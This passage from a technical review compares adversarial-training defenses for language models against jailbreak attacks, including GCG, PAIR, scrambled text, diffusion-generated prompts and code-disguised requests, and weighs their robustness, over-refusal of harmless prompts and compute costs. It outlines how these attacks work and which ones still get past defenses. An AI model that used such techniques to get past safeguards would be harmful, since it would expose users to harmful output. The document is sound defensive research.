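where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains rephrasings of $x$, and $x' + \delta$ is shorthand for adding $\delta$ to the embeddings of $x'$. The rephrasings come from PAP, an attack that rewrites requests with a list of preset strategies and is cheap to run. In each batch, the perturbation starts from rephrased requests with probability $\alpha$ and from the original ones otherwise.

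The MixAT paper compares MixAT with a variant, DualAT, which trains on rephrased requests and on perturbed original requests but doesn't perturb the rephrased ones. If prompts were points on a line, with the original request at 0, a rephrasing at 5 and a maximum perturbation of $\epsilon = 1$, DualAT would train on the interval from −1 to 1 and on the single point 5. MixAT would train on the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 4 to 6, so only MixAT would cover a jailbreak at 5.7.

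The table shows results on Zephyr-7B, in percent. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeded, counting the plain request as an attack. The last column shows the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered. Dékány and colleagues trained the CAT and LAT models themselves.

| Training | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
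| None | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| LAT, KL version | 85.0 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| LAT, supervised version | 27.5 | 20.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| Rephrasings only | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on rephrasings alone protects fairly well against PAIR, which also rewrites requests in fluent English, but GCG still succeeds more than half the time. Combining rephrasings with embedding perturbations works much better than either does alone. The evidence for perturbing the rephrasings themselves, as MixAT does, is weaker. All the attack rates are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 requests per attack. MixAT's advantage over DualAT in the "any attack" column would then be about three requests.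 However, MixAT answered many more of the XSTest prompts than DualAT did.

The two LAT rows probably understate what LAT can do. One version hardly protected the model, and the other scored 22.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers. LAT is known to need careful tuning, and MixAT was well tuned for Zephyr because Dékány and colleagues made most of their design choices on that model.

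On Llama-3-8B, they also tested the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. At least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests, compared with 90.0% for the undefended model and 82.5% for CAT. Human-written templates were the most successful attack, at 25.0%, followed by PAP at 22.5%. According to the paper's abstract, earlier defenses exceed 50% on this measure, but the released LAT model does not.

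Adding attacks can raise the "any attack" rate but never lower it, so MixAT's low figures on these seven attacks may not hold when others are included.

### Prompts from a diffusion language model

Hu and colleagues added an attack that no earlier defense had trained on. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary chat model writes from left to right. Given the opening of a harmful answer, the diffusion model fills in a prompt that might have led to it. These prompts are not tailored to one target model, and they transfer between models much better than GCG's suffixes do.

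They used 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench, and used StrongREJECT to judge the answers. Each attack made many attempts at a request, which counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. "Scrambled" is the Best-of-N attack, which tries 1,000 versions of the request with shuffled letters, random capitals and altered characters. "Direct" sends the plain request 1,000 times and samples a new answer each time. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B in percent.

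| Model | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled | Direct | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
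| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

DAT is Hu and colleagues' own method, distributional adversarial training.

With a thousand attempts per request, scrambled text jailbroke the undefended model on 99 of 100 requests and the LAT model on none. But LAT was little better than no defense against diffusion prompts.

The 94% is the share of requests that were broken, and a single prompt may succeed far less often. Hu and colleagues report using 1,024 diffusion prompts. If they tried that many on each request, and each prompt had the same independent chance of working, a 0.3% chance would be enough to break 94% of requests. If 1,024 is the total, with about ten per request, the chance would have to be about 24%. A 0.3% chance would mainly worry developers who face persistent attackers, while 24% would worry anyone. Persistence alone doesn't explain the result, because 1,000 plain or scrambled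 requests almost never worked on LAT.

Two of the paper's authors, Stephan Günnemann and Leo Schwinn, also worked on CAT and, with a third author, David Lüdke, helped invent the diffusion attack. CAT does badly in these tests, so the shared authorship did not obviously favor it. The greater concern is that DAT trains on prompts generated by the same method the attack uses, although the harmful requests in training and testing came from different collections.

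### Covering more prompts and resisting worse perturbations

Hu and colleagues explain these failures by separating two ways in which adversarial training can fall short. Ideally, training would minimize

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{y}) \sim \tilde{q}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\, \hat{y})\Big]$$

where $\tilde{q}$ is the distribution of all natural prompts that come with harmful answers $\hat{y}$. The maximum asks for the worst perturbation near a given prompt. The average asks for protection across all such prompts. CAT and LAT put their effort into the maximum and take the average over a small, fixed set of requests, so a request in a very different style may lie far from anything in training.

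DAT improves the average as follows.

1. For each of 100 harmful requests in HarmBench's training set, take the opening of a compliant answer and have the diffusion model LLaDA-8B write 1,000 prompts that could precede it.
2. Send these prompts to the model that will be trained, score its answers with StrongREJECT, and keep the 16 most effective prompts per request.
3. Train on the resulting 1,600 prompts with CAT's embedding perturbations, using 20 attack steps and no practical limit on the size of the perturbation.
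4. Add a KL penalty on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usual behavior.

The best-controlled comparison is between DAT and CAT, because Hu and colleagues trained both models with the same number of updates. Diffusion prompts jailbroke CAT on 88% of requests and DAT on 32%. Both models answered the same share of XSTest prompts, so DAT did not gain its robustness by refusing more of them. The comparison with LAT is less controlled because Hu and colleagues used the released LAT model, which was trained on different data.

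The model in the "diffusion prompts only" row was trained without step 3's perturbations. It resisted diffusion prompts at least as well as DAT did, but scrambled text succeeded on 88% of requests. CAT is instead weak against diffusion prompts. For each of these two models, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests, and combining their methods reduced this to 36%. Wider coverage and local robustness therefore seem to protect against different attacks, and a model needs both.

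The choice of training prompts also affected robustness. In further runs, the diffusion attack's success rate was 22% after training on the 16 most effective prompts per request, 54% with one effective prompt per request, and 61% with the 16 least effective. Hu and colleagues conclude that the training prompts must naturally lead to harmful answers. But even the least effective prompts gave a lower success rate than CAT's 88%, so some of the benefit may come from variety alone. These runs had somewhat lower XSTest compliance, around 40%, which may explain part of the difference, as well as the gap between 22% here and 32% in the main table.

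They attribute MixAT's failure to its use of attacks such as GCG, which exploit the quirks of one model. This is not fully convincing, because MixAT is based on PAP, whose rephrasings are fluent and do not depend on the target model. MixAT may instead fail because PAP covers too few styles.

The paper also offers a theorem. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ be the same risk with prompts drawn from the diffusion model instead of $\tilde{q}$. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

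$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between real prompts and the diffusion model's prompts for the same answer. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ can never differ by more than $2M$, so the theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, and nobody has measured it. The training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. The loss has no lower bound, because Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cut-offs, and keeping 16 prompts out of 1,000 changes the distribution. The experiments are much better evidence for DAT than the theorem is.

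### Requests hidden in code

Later tests on Llama-3-8B include two attacks that disguise a request as a programming task. *Beyond Surface Alignment* used CodeAttack, and Chen and colleagues used CodeChameleon, which also encrypts the request. The CodeAttack column gives success rates in percent, and the CodeChameleon column gives average StrongREJECT scores out of 100, so the two columns are not comparable.

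| Model | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.1 | 22.3 |
| Refusal training only | 58.8 | not tested |
| Circuit breakers | 45.7 | not tested |
| LAT | 49.2 | 19.2 |
| ReFAT | not tested | 18.7 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 19.1 |
| DAT | not tested | 19.0 |
| Target-free LAT | not tested | 8.3 |

LAT still let through about half of the CodeAttack requests, only slightly fewer than refusal training without an adversary. LAT, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and DAT all scored within a point of each other against CodeChameleon and barely improved on the undefended model. This is one of the few DAT results from outside the team that developed it, and it suggests that diffusion prompts do not cover encrypted code.

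DeepRefusal stopped CodeAttack almost completely in its developers' tests, but it did no better than the other older methods against CodeChameleon. CodeChameleon's encryption may explain the difference, since a model may not detect that a request is harmful until it has decoded it. Chen and colleagues also retrained all the older methods with the same LoRA configuration, so their version of DeepRefusal may be weaker than the original.

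The older methods did better on the same team's multilingual test. On Llama-3-8B, LAT lowered the average score from 10.0 to 4.2 and ReFAT to 4.6. On Mistral-7B, the score fell from 34.5 to 11.3 with LAT and to 10.7 with ReFAT. These results show no sign that ReFAT generally fails in other languages, which Yu and colleagues had worried about after an attack in Italian succeeded.

All of these attacks are automated or follow fixed templates. A human attacker can also lead up to a harmful request over several turns and adapt to each reply. Li, Han and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, reported in 2024 that defenses did not yet withstand such attackers.

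### Why LAT's GCG scores differ

Most of the papers test GCG, and the attack success rates they report for LAT on Llama-3-8B range from 0% to 17.5%. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Tested by | LAT model | Undefended | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Average of three training runs | 19.7 | 0.9 |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | Not specified | 24.0 | 2.0 |
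| Hu and colleagues | Released model | 39.0 | 9.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | Released model | 27.1 | 9.06 |
| Dékány and colleagues | Released model | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| Dékány and colleagues | Their own training run | 47.5 | 17.5 |

At least three outside teams tested the same released model, so differences in training cannot explain why their results range from 0% to 9.06%.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues measured GCG's success rate on the undefended Llama-3-8B as 19.7% with StrongREJECT and 59.6% with the HarmBench judge. Yu and colleagues averaged three judges, including HarmBench's, which would tend to give a higher figure than StrongREJECT alone. But Hu and colleagues used StrongREJECT and still got 9%, so the judge doesn't fully explain the difference.

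The number of attempts also differs. GCG produces a series of candidate prompts as it searches. Hu and colleagues tried each one on the model and counted a jailbreak as successful if any of them worked. Testing only the final prompt would give a lower success rate. Hu and colleagues also used different requests from the other teams, and some requests are easier to jailbreak than others.

Chance also accounts for some of the spread. If the true rate were 9%, a test with 40 requests would find no successes about 2% of the time. *Beyond Surface Alignment* ran GCG on 100 requests, where the difference between 2 and 9 successes is borderline significant. It repeated the attack with three random seeds and reported an average of 2% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The results of 9% and 9.06% come from different requests, judges and attack settings, so their agreement is probably a coincidence.

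Attacks that succeeded more often against the undefended model did not reliably succeed more often against the LAT model. Dékány and colleagues reported the highest attack success rate for the undefended model and the lowest for the released LAT model. Running one set of GCG prompts against the released model and scoring the answers with every judge would show how much each factor contributes.

The outside results for PAIR are more consistent. Three teams tested the released model and found 15%, 20% and 20.7%, although they used different requests and at least two of them used different attacker models. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 3.3%. For an attack in ordinary English, 15% to 20% is therefore a better estimate than the original figure. For GCG, every test of LAT on Llama-3-8B found a reduction of about three-fifths or more, and most found a larger one. The reduction was smaller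 on Zephyr-7B with the KL version of LAT, from 85.0% to 45.0%.

### How many harmless requests the models refuse

Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests written by GPT-4. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. The next table compares this result with later tests on Llama-3-8B, showing the percentage of harmless prompts each model answered.

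| Test | Undefended | LAT | ReFAT | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's requests, Sheshadri and colleagues | 100.0 | 99.8 | – | – |
| Harmless requests, Dékány and colleagues | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | 65.0 |
| XSTest, Yu and colleagues | 97.2 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| XSTest, Dékány and colleagues | 98.0 | 63.6 | – | 48.4 |
| XSTest, Hu and colleagues | 66.0 | 44.4 | – | 46.4 |
| OR-Bench, Chen and colleagues | 90.0 | 61.6 | 70.1 | – |

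In terms of refusals, the OR-Bench row means that over-refusal rose from about 10% to 38% with LAT and 30% with ReFAT.

The choice of prompts explains much of the disagreement. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, the same released LAT model answered every request in one harmless set but only 63.6% of XSTest's prompts, which sound dangerous. LAT models seem to answer plainly harmless requests but refuse many harmless requests that contain alarming words. A test with only plainly harmless requests would miss this over-refusal.

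Yu and colleagues' XSTest scores disagree with the other two sets, even though all three come from the same LAT model. A likely reason is that they took compliance rates from the three judges that also scored their attacks, and those judges are trained to detect harmful answers. A refusal is harmless, so such a judge may not detect it. Their test also used only 100 XSTest prompts, and ReFAT had trained on the other 150. ReFAT's 97.6% compliance rate is therefore poor evidence that it avoids over-refusal, and the OR-Bench result is more informative.

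Hu and colleagues seem to have scored XSTest more strictly than the others, since even the undefended model answered only 66.0%. The rate still fell sharply with LAT, by 22 points in their test and 34 points in Dékány and colleagues'.

How much over-refusal increases depends on the base model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, LAT raised over-refusal on OR-Bench from 5.6% to 21.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 1.2% to 4.7% for Mistral-7B. ReFAT led to less over-refusal than LAT on all three models tested. Llama-3-8B, the third model, refused the most before training and had the largest increase.

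Over-refusal also depends on the training data. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, separate from those in the test, which probably helped their own method reach 19.5% over-refusal on Llama-3-8B. They describe using the same base model and LoRA configuration for all methods, but it is unclear whether the older methods also trained on these prompts. The released LAT model's only training data for limiting over-refusal were ordinary UltraChat conversations.

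A defense with high over-refusal may be robust only because it refuses so much. This may be true of MixAT on Llama-3-8B. In its developers' own tests, the model answered only 40.0% of XSTest prompts, compared with 74.0% for Zephyr trained with MixAT. But refusing more does not automatically make a model robust. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Llama-3-8B had a higher over-refusal rate after plain refusal training (39.5%) than after LAT (28.5%), yet GCG succeeded 62.0% of the time after refusal training and 2.0% after LAT. DeepRefusal's over-refusal rate was about the same as LAT's.

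A fair comparison would measure each method's robustness at the same level of over-refusal. Hu and colleagues did this for a few methods by varying the weight of the KL penalty and the number of attack steps. At every level of XSTest compliance, DAT resisted diffusion prompts better than CAT and MixAT. Even when DAT was tuned to answer nearly as many XSTest prompts as the original model, it was as robust as the earlier methods. The comparison did not cover other attacks.

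### Losses in math and science

MMLU scores suggest that LAT does little harm to general ability, but other tests show larger losses. *Beyond Surface Alignment* tested the defended models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that require several steps of written working. LAT lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 75.4% to 60.4%, although its MMLU score fell by less than two points. The GSM8K score was 70.5% after refusal training alone and 72.4% after DeepRefusal. GSM8K may show more damage because one wrong step can spoil the answer, whereas a model can answer MMLU by picking a letter.

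The same table lists 42.8% for Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, which would be an even larger loss. This number is probably a mistake, because the GSM8K and MMLU scores in that row match those for Mistral-7B with circuit breakers to two decimal places. One row may be a copy of the other. The paper nevertheless takes the low score as a sign that circuit breakers produce nonsense.

Results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, are similar, with large differences between training runs. Dékány and colleagues measured 79.1% for the undefended Llama-3-8B, 73.1% for the released LAT model and 57.9% for their own LAT run. Hu and colleagues found a smaller drop for the released model, from 81.5% to 78.4%. MixAT and DAT did not lower Llama-3-8B's score, but DAT lowered Qwen2.5-14B's from 86.2% to 81.6%.

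Chen and colleagues averaged scores on three tests, which were a harder set of science questions, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. LAT lowered the average for Llama-3-8B from 63.9% to 61.9%, and ReFAT lowered it to 61.5%. A 15-point fall on GSM8K alone would have lowered the average by 5 points, unless the other scores rose, so their version of LAT was probably less harmful than the one in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. LAT can therefore cause severe damage but doesn't always do so, and a developer would have to check for it with tests that require longer answers.

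### Larger models and practical use

Sheshadri et al. and Yu et al. tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Brugere et al. later trained models with up to 14 billion parameters using LAT and ReFAT, and Dékány et al. applied MixAT to Qwen2.5-32B.

Diffusion prompts still worked on Qwen2.5-14B, the one larger model that Hu and colleagues tried. They succeeded on 92% of requests with CAT, 75% with MixAT and 14% with DAT. Over-refusal also remained a problem, as the share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with CAT, 38.8% with MixAT and 46.4% with DAT.

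Sheshadri and colleagues describe the public chat version of their LAT model as a research demo, built to show what one technique could do, and say that a product would combine every available defense. The ReFAT paper does not report any use of ReFAT in Meta's released models, although three of its four authors worked at Meta and the fourth was an intern there or worked at a university.

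## Compute cost

Low compute use is a major argument for LAT and ReFAT. According to published figures, R2D2 uses 5 to 729 times as much compute as LAT, and LAT uses about nine times as much as ReFAT. The wide range for R2D2 comes mostly from differences in what the teams counted and how they ran R2D2.

### What a pass count measures

A forward pass runs a text through the model once. A backward pass then goes back through the layers to compute how a loss would change with the activations or the weights. Papers usually measure compute cost as the total number of forward and backward passes, because this number does not depend on the hardware or the quality of the code.

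He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, convert passes into arithmetic operations. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $T$ tokens, a forward pass takes about $2NT$ operations. A backward pass takes another $2NT$ if it only computes the gradient for a perturbation, and $4NT$ if it also computes gradients for all the weights. LoRA leaves nearly all the weights frozen, so its backward passes take about as many operations as its forward passes. Counting all passes as equal is therefore a fair approximation if the texts have similar lengths.

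The number of passes does not show whether a GPU can run many of them in parallel, how much memory they need, what it takes to produce the training data, or how many trial runs a team needs to find good settings.

### Passes per training example

Yu and colleagues give these counts for each method. The last two columns follow from theirs.

| Method | Forward | Backward | Total | Relative to refusal training |
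|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| CAT and LAT | 11 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 | 2,572 | 1,286 |

The larger numbers seem to come from Xhonneux and colleagues, who counted the passes needed for a single attack. R2D2 improves a prompt with five steps of GCG. Each step tries 512 candidates, so the attack takes $5 \times (512 + 1) = 2{,}565$ forward passes and 5 backward passes. CAT's attack takes ten of each. Adding one forward and one backward pass for the weight update gives the figures in the table.

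Yu and colleagues report that R2D2 needs 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, but that figure matches the ratio for forward passes alone, $2{,}566/1.5 \approx 1{,}711$. Including backward passes, the ratio is $2{,}572/2.5 \approx 1{,}030$. CAT and LAT need $22/2.5 = 8.8$ times as many total passes as ReFAT, which Yu and colleagues round to 10.

ReFAT's extra half pass pays for recomputing the refusal direction. Every fourth step, the model reads 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and each step trains on a batch of 32 examples, so the extra cost per example is

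$$\frac{32 + 32}{4 \times 32} = 0.5$$

The same table lists half an extra pass for Gemma-7B, but the batch size for that model was 8. With that batch size, the formula gives two extra passes, so ReFAT uses twice as much compute as refusal training, and CAT uses only 5.5 times as much as ReFAT. For the other two models, half a pass is, if anything, too high, because the extra passes process only requests, while training passes also process answers.

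ReFAT's low compute use also depends on a rough estimate of the refusal direction. Using the 500 prompts of each kind from Yu and colleagues' analysis would add $1{,}000/128 \approx 7.8$ passes per example, and ReFAT would then save only about half of LAT's compute. Recomputing the direction less often would reduce the added compute.

All the ratios also need correcting because CAT, LAT and R2D2 attack only the harmful examples, and half of the training data here was harmless. Averaged over both halves, CAT needs $(22 + 2)/2 = 12$ passes per example and R2D2 about 1,287. ReFAT still needs 2.5, because its half pass was already an average over the whole batch. Over a full run, CAT therefore needs about 5 times as many passes as ReFAT, and R2D2 about 515 times as many.

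### Why the counts for R2D2 disagree

Sheshadri and colleagues put R2D2 at 6,558 times the compute of refusal training and LAT at 9 times, so R2D2 takes about 729 times as much compute as LAT. In Yu and colleagues' table, the ratio is only 117. The ratios differ mainly because Sheshadri and colleagues counted whole training runs, and a longer run with more attacks in each batch takes more compute even if each attack takes the same amount.

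Xhonneux and colleagues count passes both per attack and over all of training, and the two counts give very different ratios. One R2D2 attack takes 128.5 times as many passes as one CAT attack. For the training totals, they assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attacks in each, whereas CAT makes 780 updates with 8. The totals are 165,632,000 passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for CAT, a ratio of 708. (The figure of 299 in their introduction compares R2D2 with CAPO, which takes more than twice as many passes as CAT.) Sheshadri and colleagues say they used this counting method, and their ratio is close to 708.

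The assumed R2D2 run of 64,000 attacks is probably too large. R2D2's developers described 500 updates with 8 attacks each, or 4,000 in total. At 2,570 passes per attack, that is about 10 million passes, or 44 times CAT's total. They also reported that training took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU hours. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for one R2D2 update on a single A100. At that speed, 2,000 updates would take 871 GPU hours, nearly seven times the developers' figure.

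The next table collects the ratios. LAT and CAT are interchangeable for this purpose, because both use the same kind of gradient search.

| What the ratio compares | R2D2's cost relative to | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attacked example | LAT | 117 | Yu and colleagues |
| Passes in the whole run | CAT | 708 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Passes in the whole run | LAT | 729 | Sheshadri and colleagues |
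| Seconds per weight update | CAT | 490 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| GPU hours | LAT | 36 | Sheshadri and colleagues |

### Why 729 times the passes took only 36 times the GPU hours

By these figures, an average pass in R2D2 used about a twentieth of the GPU time of an average pass in LAT. The most likely reason is parallelism, though Sheshadri and colleagues say only that their pass count ignores it. The 512 candidates in a GCG step are variants of one prompt, and none depends on another's result, so a GPU can process many at once. LAT's attack steps have to run one after another, because each gradient depends on the perturbation from the previous step. With a small batch, this may leave the GPU idle much of the time.

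A forward pass with no backward pass after it also needs less memory, because it can discard activations as it goes, and this leaves room for larger batches. Sequence length probably matters too, since R2D2's attack prompts are short and many of the passes in a LAT run process long UltraChat conversations.

The mix of forward and backward passes accounts for at most a factor of 1.5 out of 20. Nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take $2NT$ operations each. LAT's passes would average $3NT$ even if its code computed gradients for all the weights in every backward pass.

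In Xhonneux and colleagues' timings, an R2D2 update took 276 times as many passes as a CAT update but 490 times as long, so R2D2 did not show the same advantage. How well GCG's candidates run in parallel must therefore depend heavily on the code and the hardware, and the ratio of 36 may not hold elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a mixture of A100 and H100 GPUs, so their GPU hours may not all be equivalent.

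Every training run took less than 12 hours. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs and every other run used one, so R2D2 took at most 96 GPU hours. LAT took a thirty-sixth of that, or at most about 2.7 GPU hours. Because R2D2 was spread across eight GPUs, its training lasted only about 4.5 times as long as LAT's.

### Costs outside the training loop

DeepRefusal needs no gradient search and fixes its direction before training starts, so each example takes the same passes as in refusal training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that training takes about 45 minutes on one A100. CAT needs many more passes per harmful example, but its 780 updates at 3.2 seconds each take 42 minutes on the same kind of GPU. The comparison is loose because the two runs used different amounts of data and CAT stored the model's weights at reduced precision, but it shows that skipping the search does not guarantee a shorter run.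 For models of this size, every method except R2D2 takes little compute.

The MixAT paper describes MixAT's runtime as comparable to that of methods that perturb only embeddings. This is plausible, since MixAT uses the same gradient search and adds only the rephrasing of requests. The version that also trains on GCG prompts needs more compute because it runs a token search too.

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) takes a large amount of compute to prepare its data, which a count of training passes would miss. To get 1,600 training prompts, Hu and colleagues generated 100,000 with the diffusion model and tried each one on the target model. Counting one pass per prompt for each of the two models gives 200,000 passes, which is an underestimate because a diffusion model fills in a text over many passes. Training once on all 1,600 prompts, with 20 attack steps for each, takes about $1{,}600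 \times 42 = 67{,}200$ passes. Preparing the data therefore took more passes than training, unless the training run went through the prompts at least three times. Developers could reuse the generated prompts for other models, although Hu and colleagues selected the 1,600 by their effect on the model they were about to train.

Targeted LAT, CAT and R2D2 train on harmful answers. Generating these takes little compute because each request needs only one short answer, but a team needs access to a model that will write them.

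Testing can take far more compute than training. At the 20 minutes per attack prompt that R2D2's developers reported for GCG, attacking one model on 400 requests takes 133 GPU hours. Both LAT and ReFAT also need a search for good settings, and testing a single setting on 40 requests takes 13 GPU hours, several times as long as a LAT run. Faster attack code would reduce this time. A team could also use a less compute-intensive attack while tuning, but it might then choose settings that later fail against GCG.

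Yu and colleagues trained CAT on three models but did not train LAT, citing limited resources. Their table lists the same number of passes for both methods, which suggests that the number of passes was not the main obstacle to training LAT.

### One attack step instead of ten

Most of the compute in CAT and LAT goes to repeating the attack step, so the obvious way to reduce it is to take fewer steps. Xhonneux and colleagues tried CAPO on Gemma 2B with a single step as large as the perturbation limit allows. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for the ten-step version. But the single step also reduced general ability more, lowering MMLU by 2.5 points instead of 1.4 and ARC-Easy by 4.6 instead of 2.6.

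With one step, a harmful example would need 4 passes instead of 22, nearly eliminating the compute advantage of ReFAT, which needs 2.5. The evidence for using one step comes from one small model tested with one attack on 40 requests, and nobody seems to have tried it with targeted LAT. Image researchers have long known that models trained with one-step attacks can fail against stronger ones, so the single-step version would be worth testing against more attacks before anyone relies on it.

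### The low-rank and circuit-guided method

He and colleagues' July 2026 method keeps LAT's repeated steps but reduces the computation in each one. By their count, an eight-step search accounts for about two-thirds of LAT's arithmetic. Their version of LAT also trains on every example without a perturbation, so removing the search altogether would cut computation by a factor of about three, not nine.

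The method has two parts. The first reduces the cost of updating the model. All the original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small edit to the activations at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are 64 perpendicular directions of length 1. The edit replaces the part of $h$ that lies along these directions with a learned value and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$, which together make up 0.007% to 0.02% of the model's parameters. The backward pass for the update can also stop at the edited layer.

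The edit has to cover many token positions. When He and colleagues applied it to only the last token of a text, GCG succeeded against the smallest model 61% of the time, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20 tokens. Later layers bring in information from earlier positions, so a disturbance at an earlier position can bypass an edit at the last token.

The second part runs the attack search on a smaller copy of the model, called a surrogate. Each layer's position-by-position network consists of thousands of units, or neurons, and the surrogate leaves out a quarter of them. He and colleagues rank neuron $j$ by

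$$s_j = \sum \Big|\, a_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j} \Big|$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $\ell$ is the loss, and the sum runs over a small set of texts. Each term estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were switched off. The neurons that remain are the "circuit" in the paper's title. The adversary finds its perturbation on the surrogate, and the full model then trains against it.

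Removing a quarter of the neurons cut the computation per step by about 20% and raised GCG's success rate on the smallest model from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised the success rate to 89%. Removing a random quarter raised it to 95%, so the choice of neurons matters a lot.

He and colleagues tested the method on classifiers, not chat models. The table shows results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified reviews that the model misclassified after a GCG attack.

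| Model | Arithmetic saved compared with LAT | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 31% | 14% | 33% |

The average saving is 29.6%. The Llama figure looks like a mistake, because it matches what the paper's formula gives without pruning. With a quarter of the neurons removed, the formula gives a saving of about 29%.

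Measured time fell by 31.8% on Pythia, as predicted, but by only 12.7% on Qwen. Memory use fell much more, from 25 to 11 gigabytes on Pythia and from 56 to 15 on Qwen. The memory savings may matter more than the reduction in computation for a team with a single small GPU.

The method loses a lot of robustness for a saving of less than half. It did better than LAT at detecting spam, though, where GCG attacks succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 29% for LAT. He et al. expect the savings to carry over to chat models, since neither part of the method depends on the classifier's output, but they leave testing robustness on those models to future work.

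The same paper reports that R2D2 takes only 5 to 22 times as much compute as LAT. Its version of R2D2 generates attacks in a few rounds and reuses them, which spreads the compute for the search over many updates. Training on real tokens can evidently take much less compute than the original R2D2 did.

### Robustness at equal cost

A few published comparisons hold the cost of training roughly constant:

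- **Hidden layers and embeddings.** Sheshadri and colleagues list the same cost, 9 times refusal training, with and without perturbations to the hidden layers. The gradient search adjusts all the perturbations together, so the small gain in robustness from the hidden layers needed no extra passes.
- **ReFAT and refusal training.** ReFAT costs 1.25 times as much by Yu and colleagues' count and was far more robust to GCG and PAIR. The extra quarter is unlikely to explain this, because training ReFAT for more than one pass through the data made it less robust.
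- **DeepRefusal with and without random removal.** The removal adds almost no computation, and it greatly reduced the success of CodeAttack.
- **DAT and CAT.** Hu and colleagues gave both the same number of updates, and DAT resisted diffusion prompts much better. The comparison is equal only if the cost of generating and filtering the prompts is left out.

Nobody has compared LAT and ReFAT at equal compute. In Yu and colleagues' tests, neither was clearly more robust, which favors ReFAT because it uses less compute, but in Brugere and colleagues' re-test, ReFAT often made models easier to attack. A fair test would train both on the same data, with one or two attack steps for LAT, or use the compute ReFAT saves to train it on more varied harmful requests. Nobody has tested R2D2 at equal compute either. In the time LAT takes, at most 2.7 GPU hours, R2D2 could make only a small fraction of its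 usual updates, and no paper reports how robust the model would be at that point.

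## Whether interpretability findings guided the designs

Interpretability research studies how neural networks produce their behavior. A finding can inspire a defense, settle a design choice that would otherwise take trial and error, or make a defense work better. Improvement is the hardest of these to establish because it requires comparing the defense with a version built without the finding.

### What LAT took from interpretability

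Two ideas drawn partly from interpretability helped motivate targeted LAT. The first is that hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesized that perturbing these layers would therefore make it easier to remove the neural circuitry behind unwanted behavior. The second is that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. They cite Jain and colleagues, who likened it to modifying a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. If harmful capabilities survive fine-tuning, an adversary that perturbs the hidden layers can elicit them, and training can then target them.

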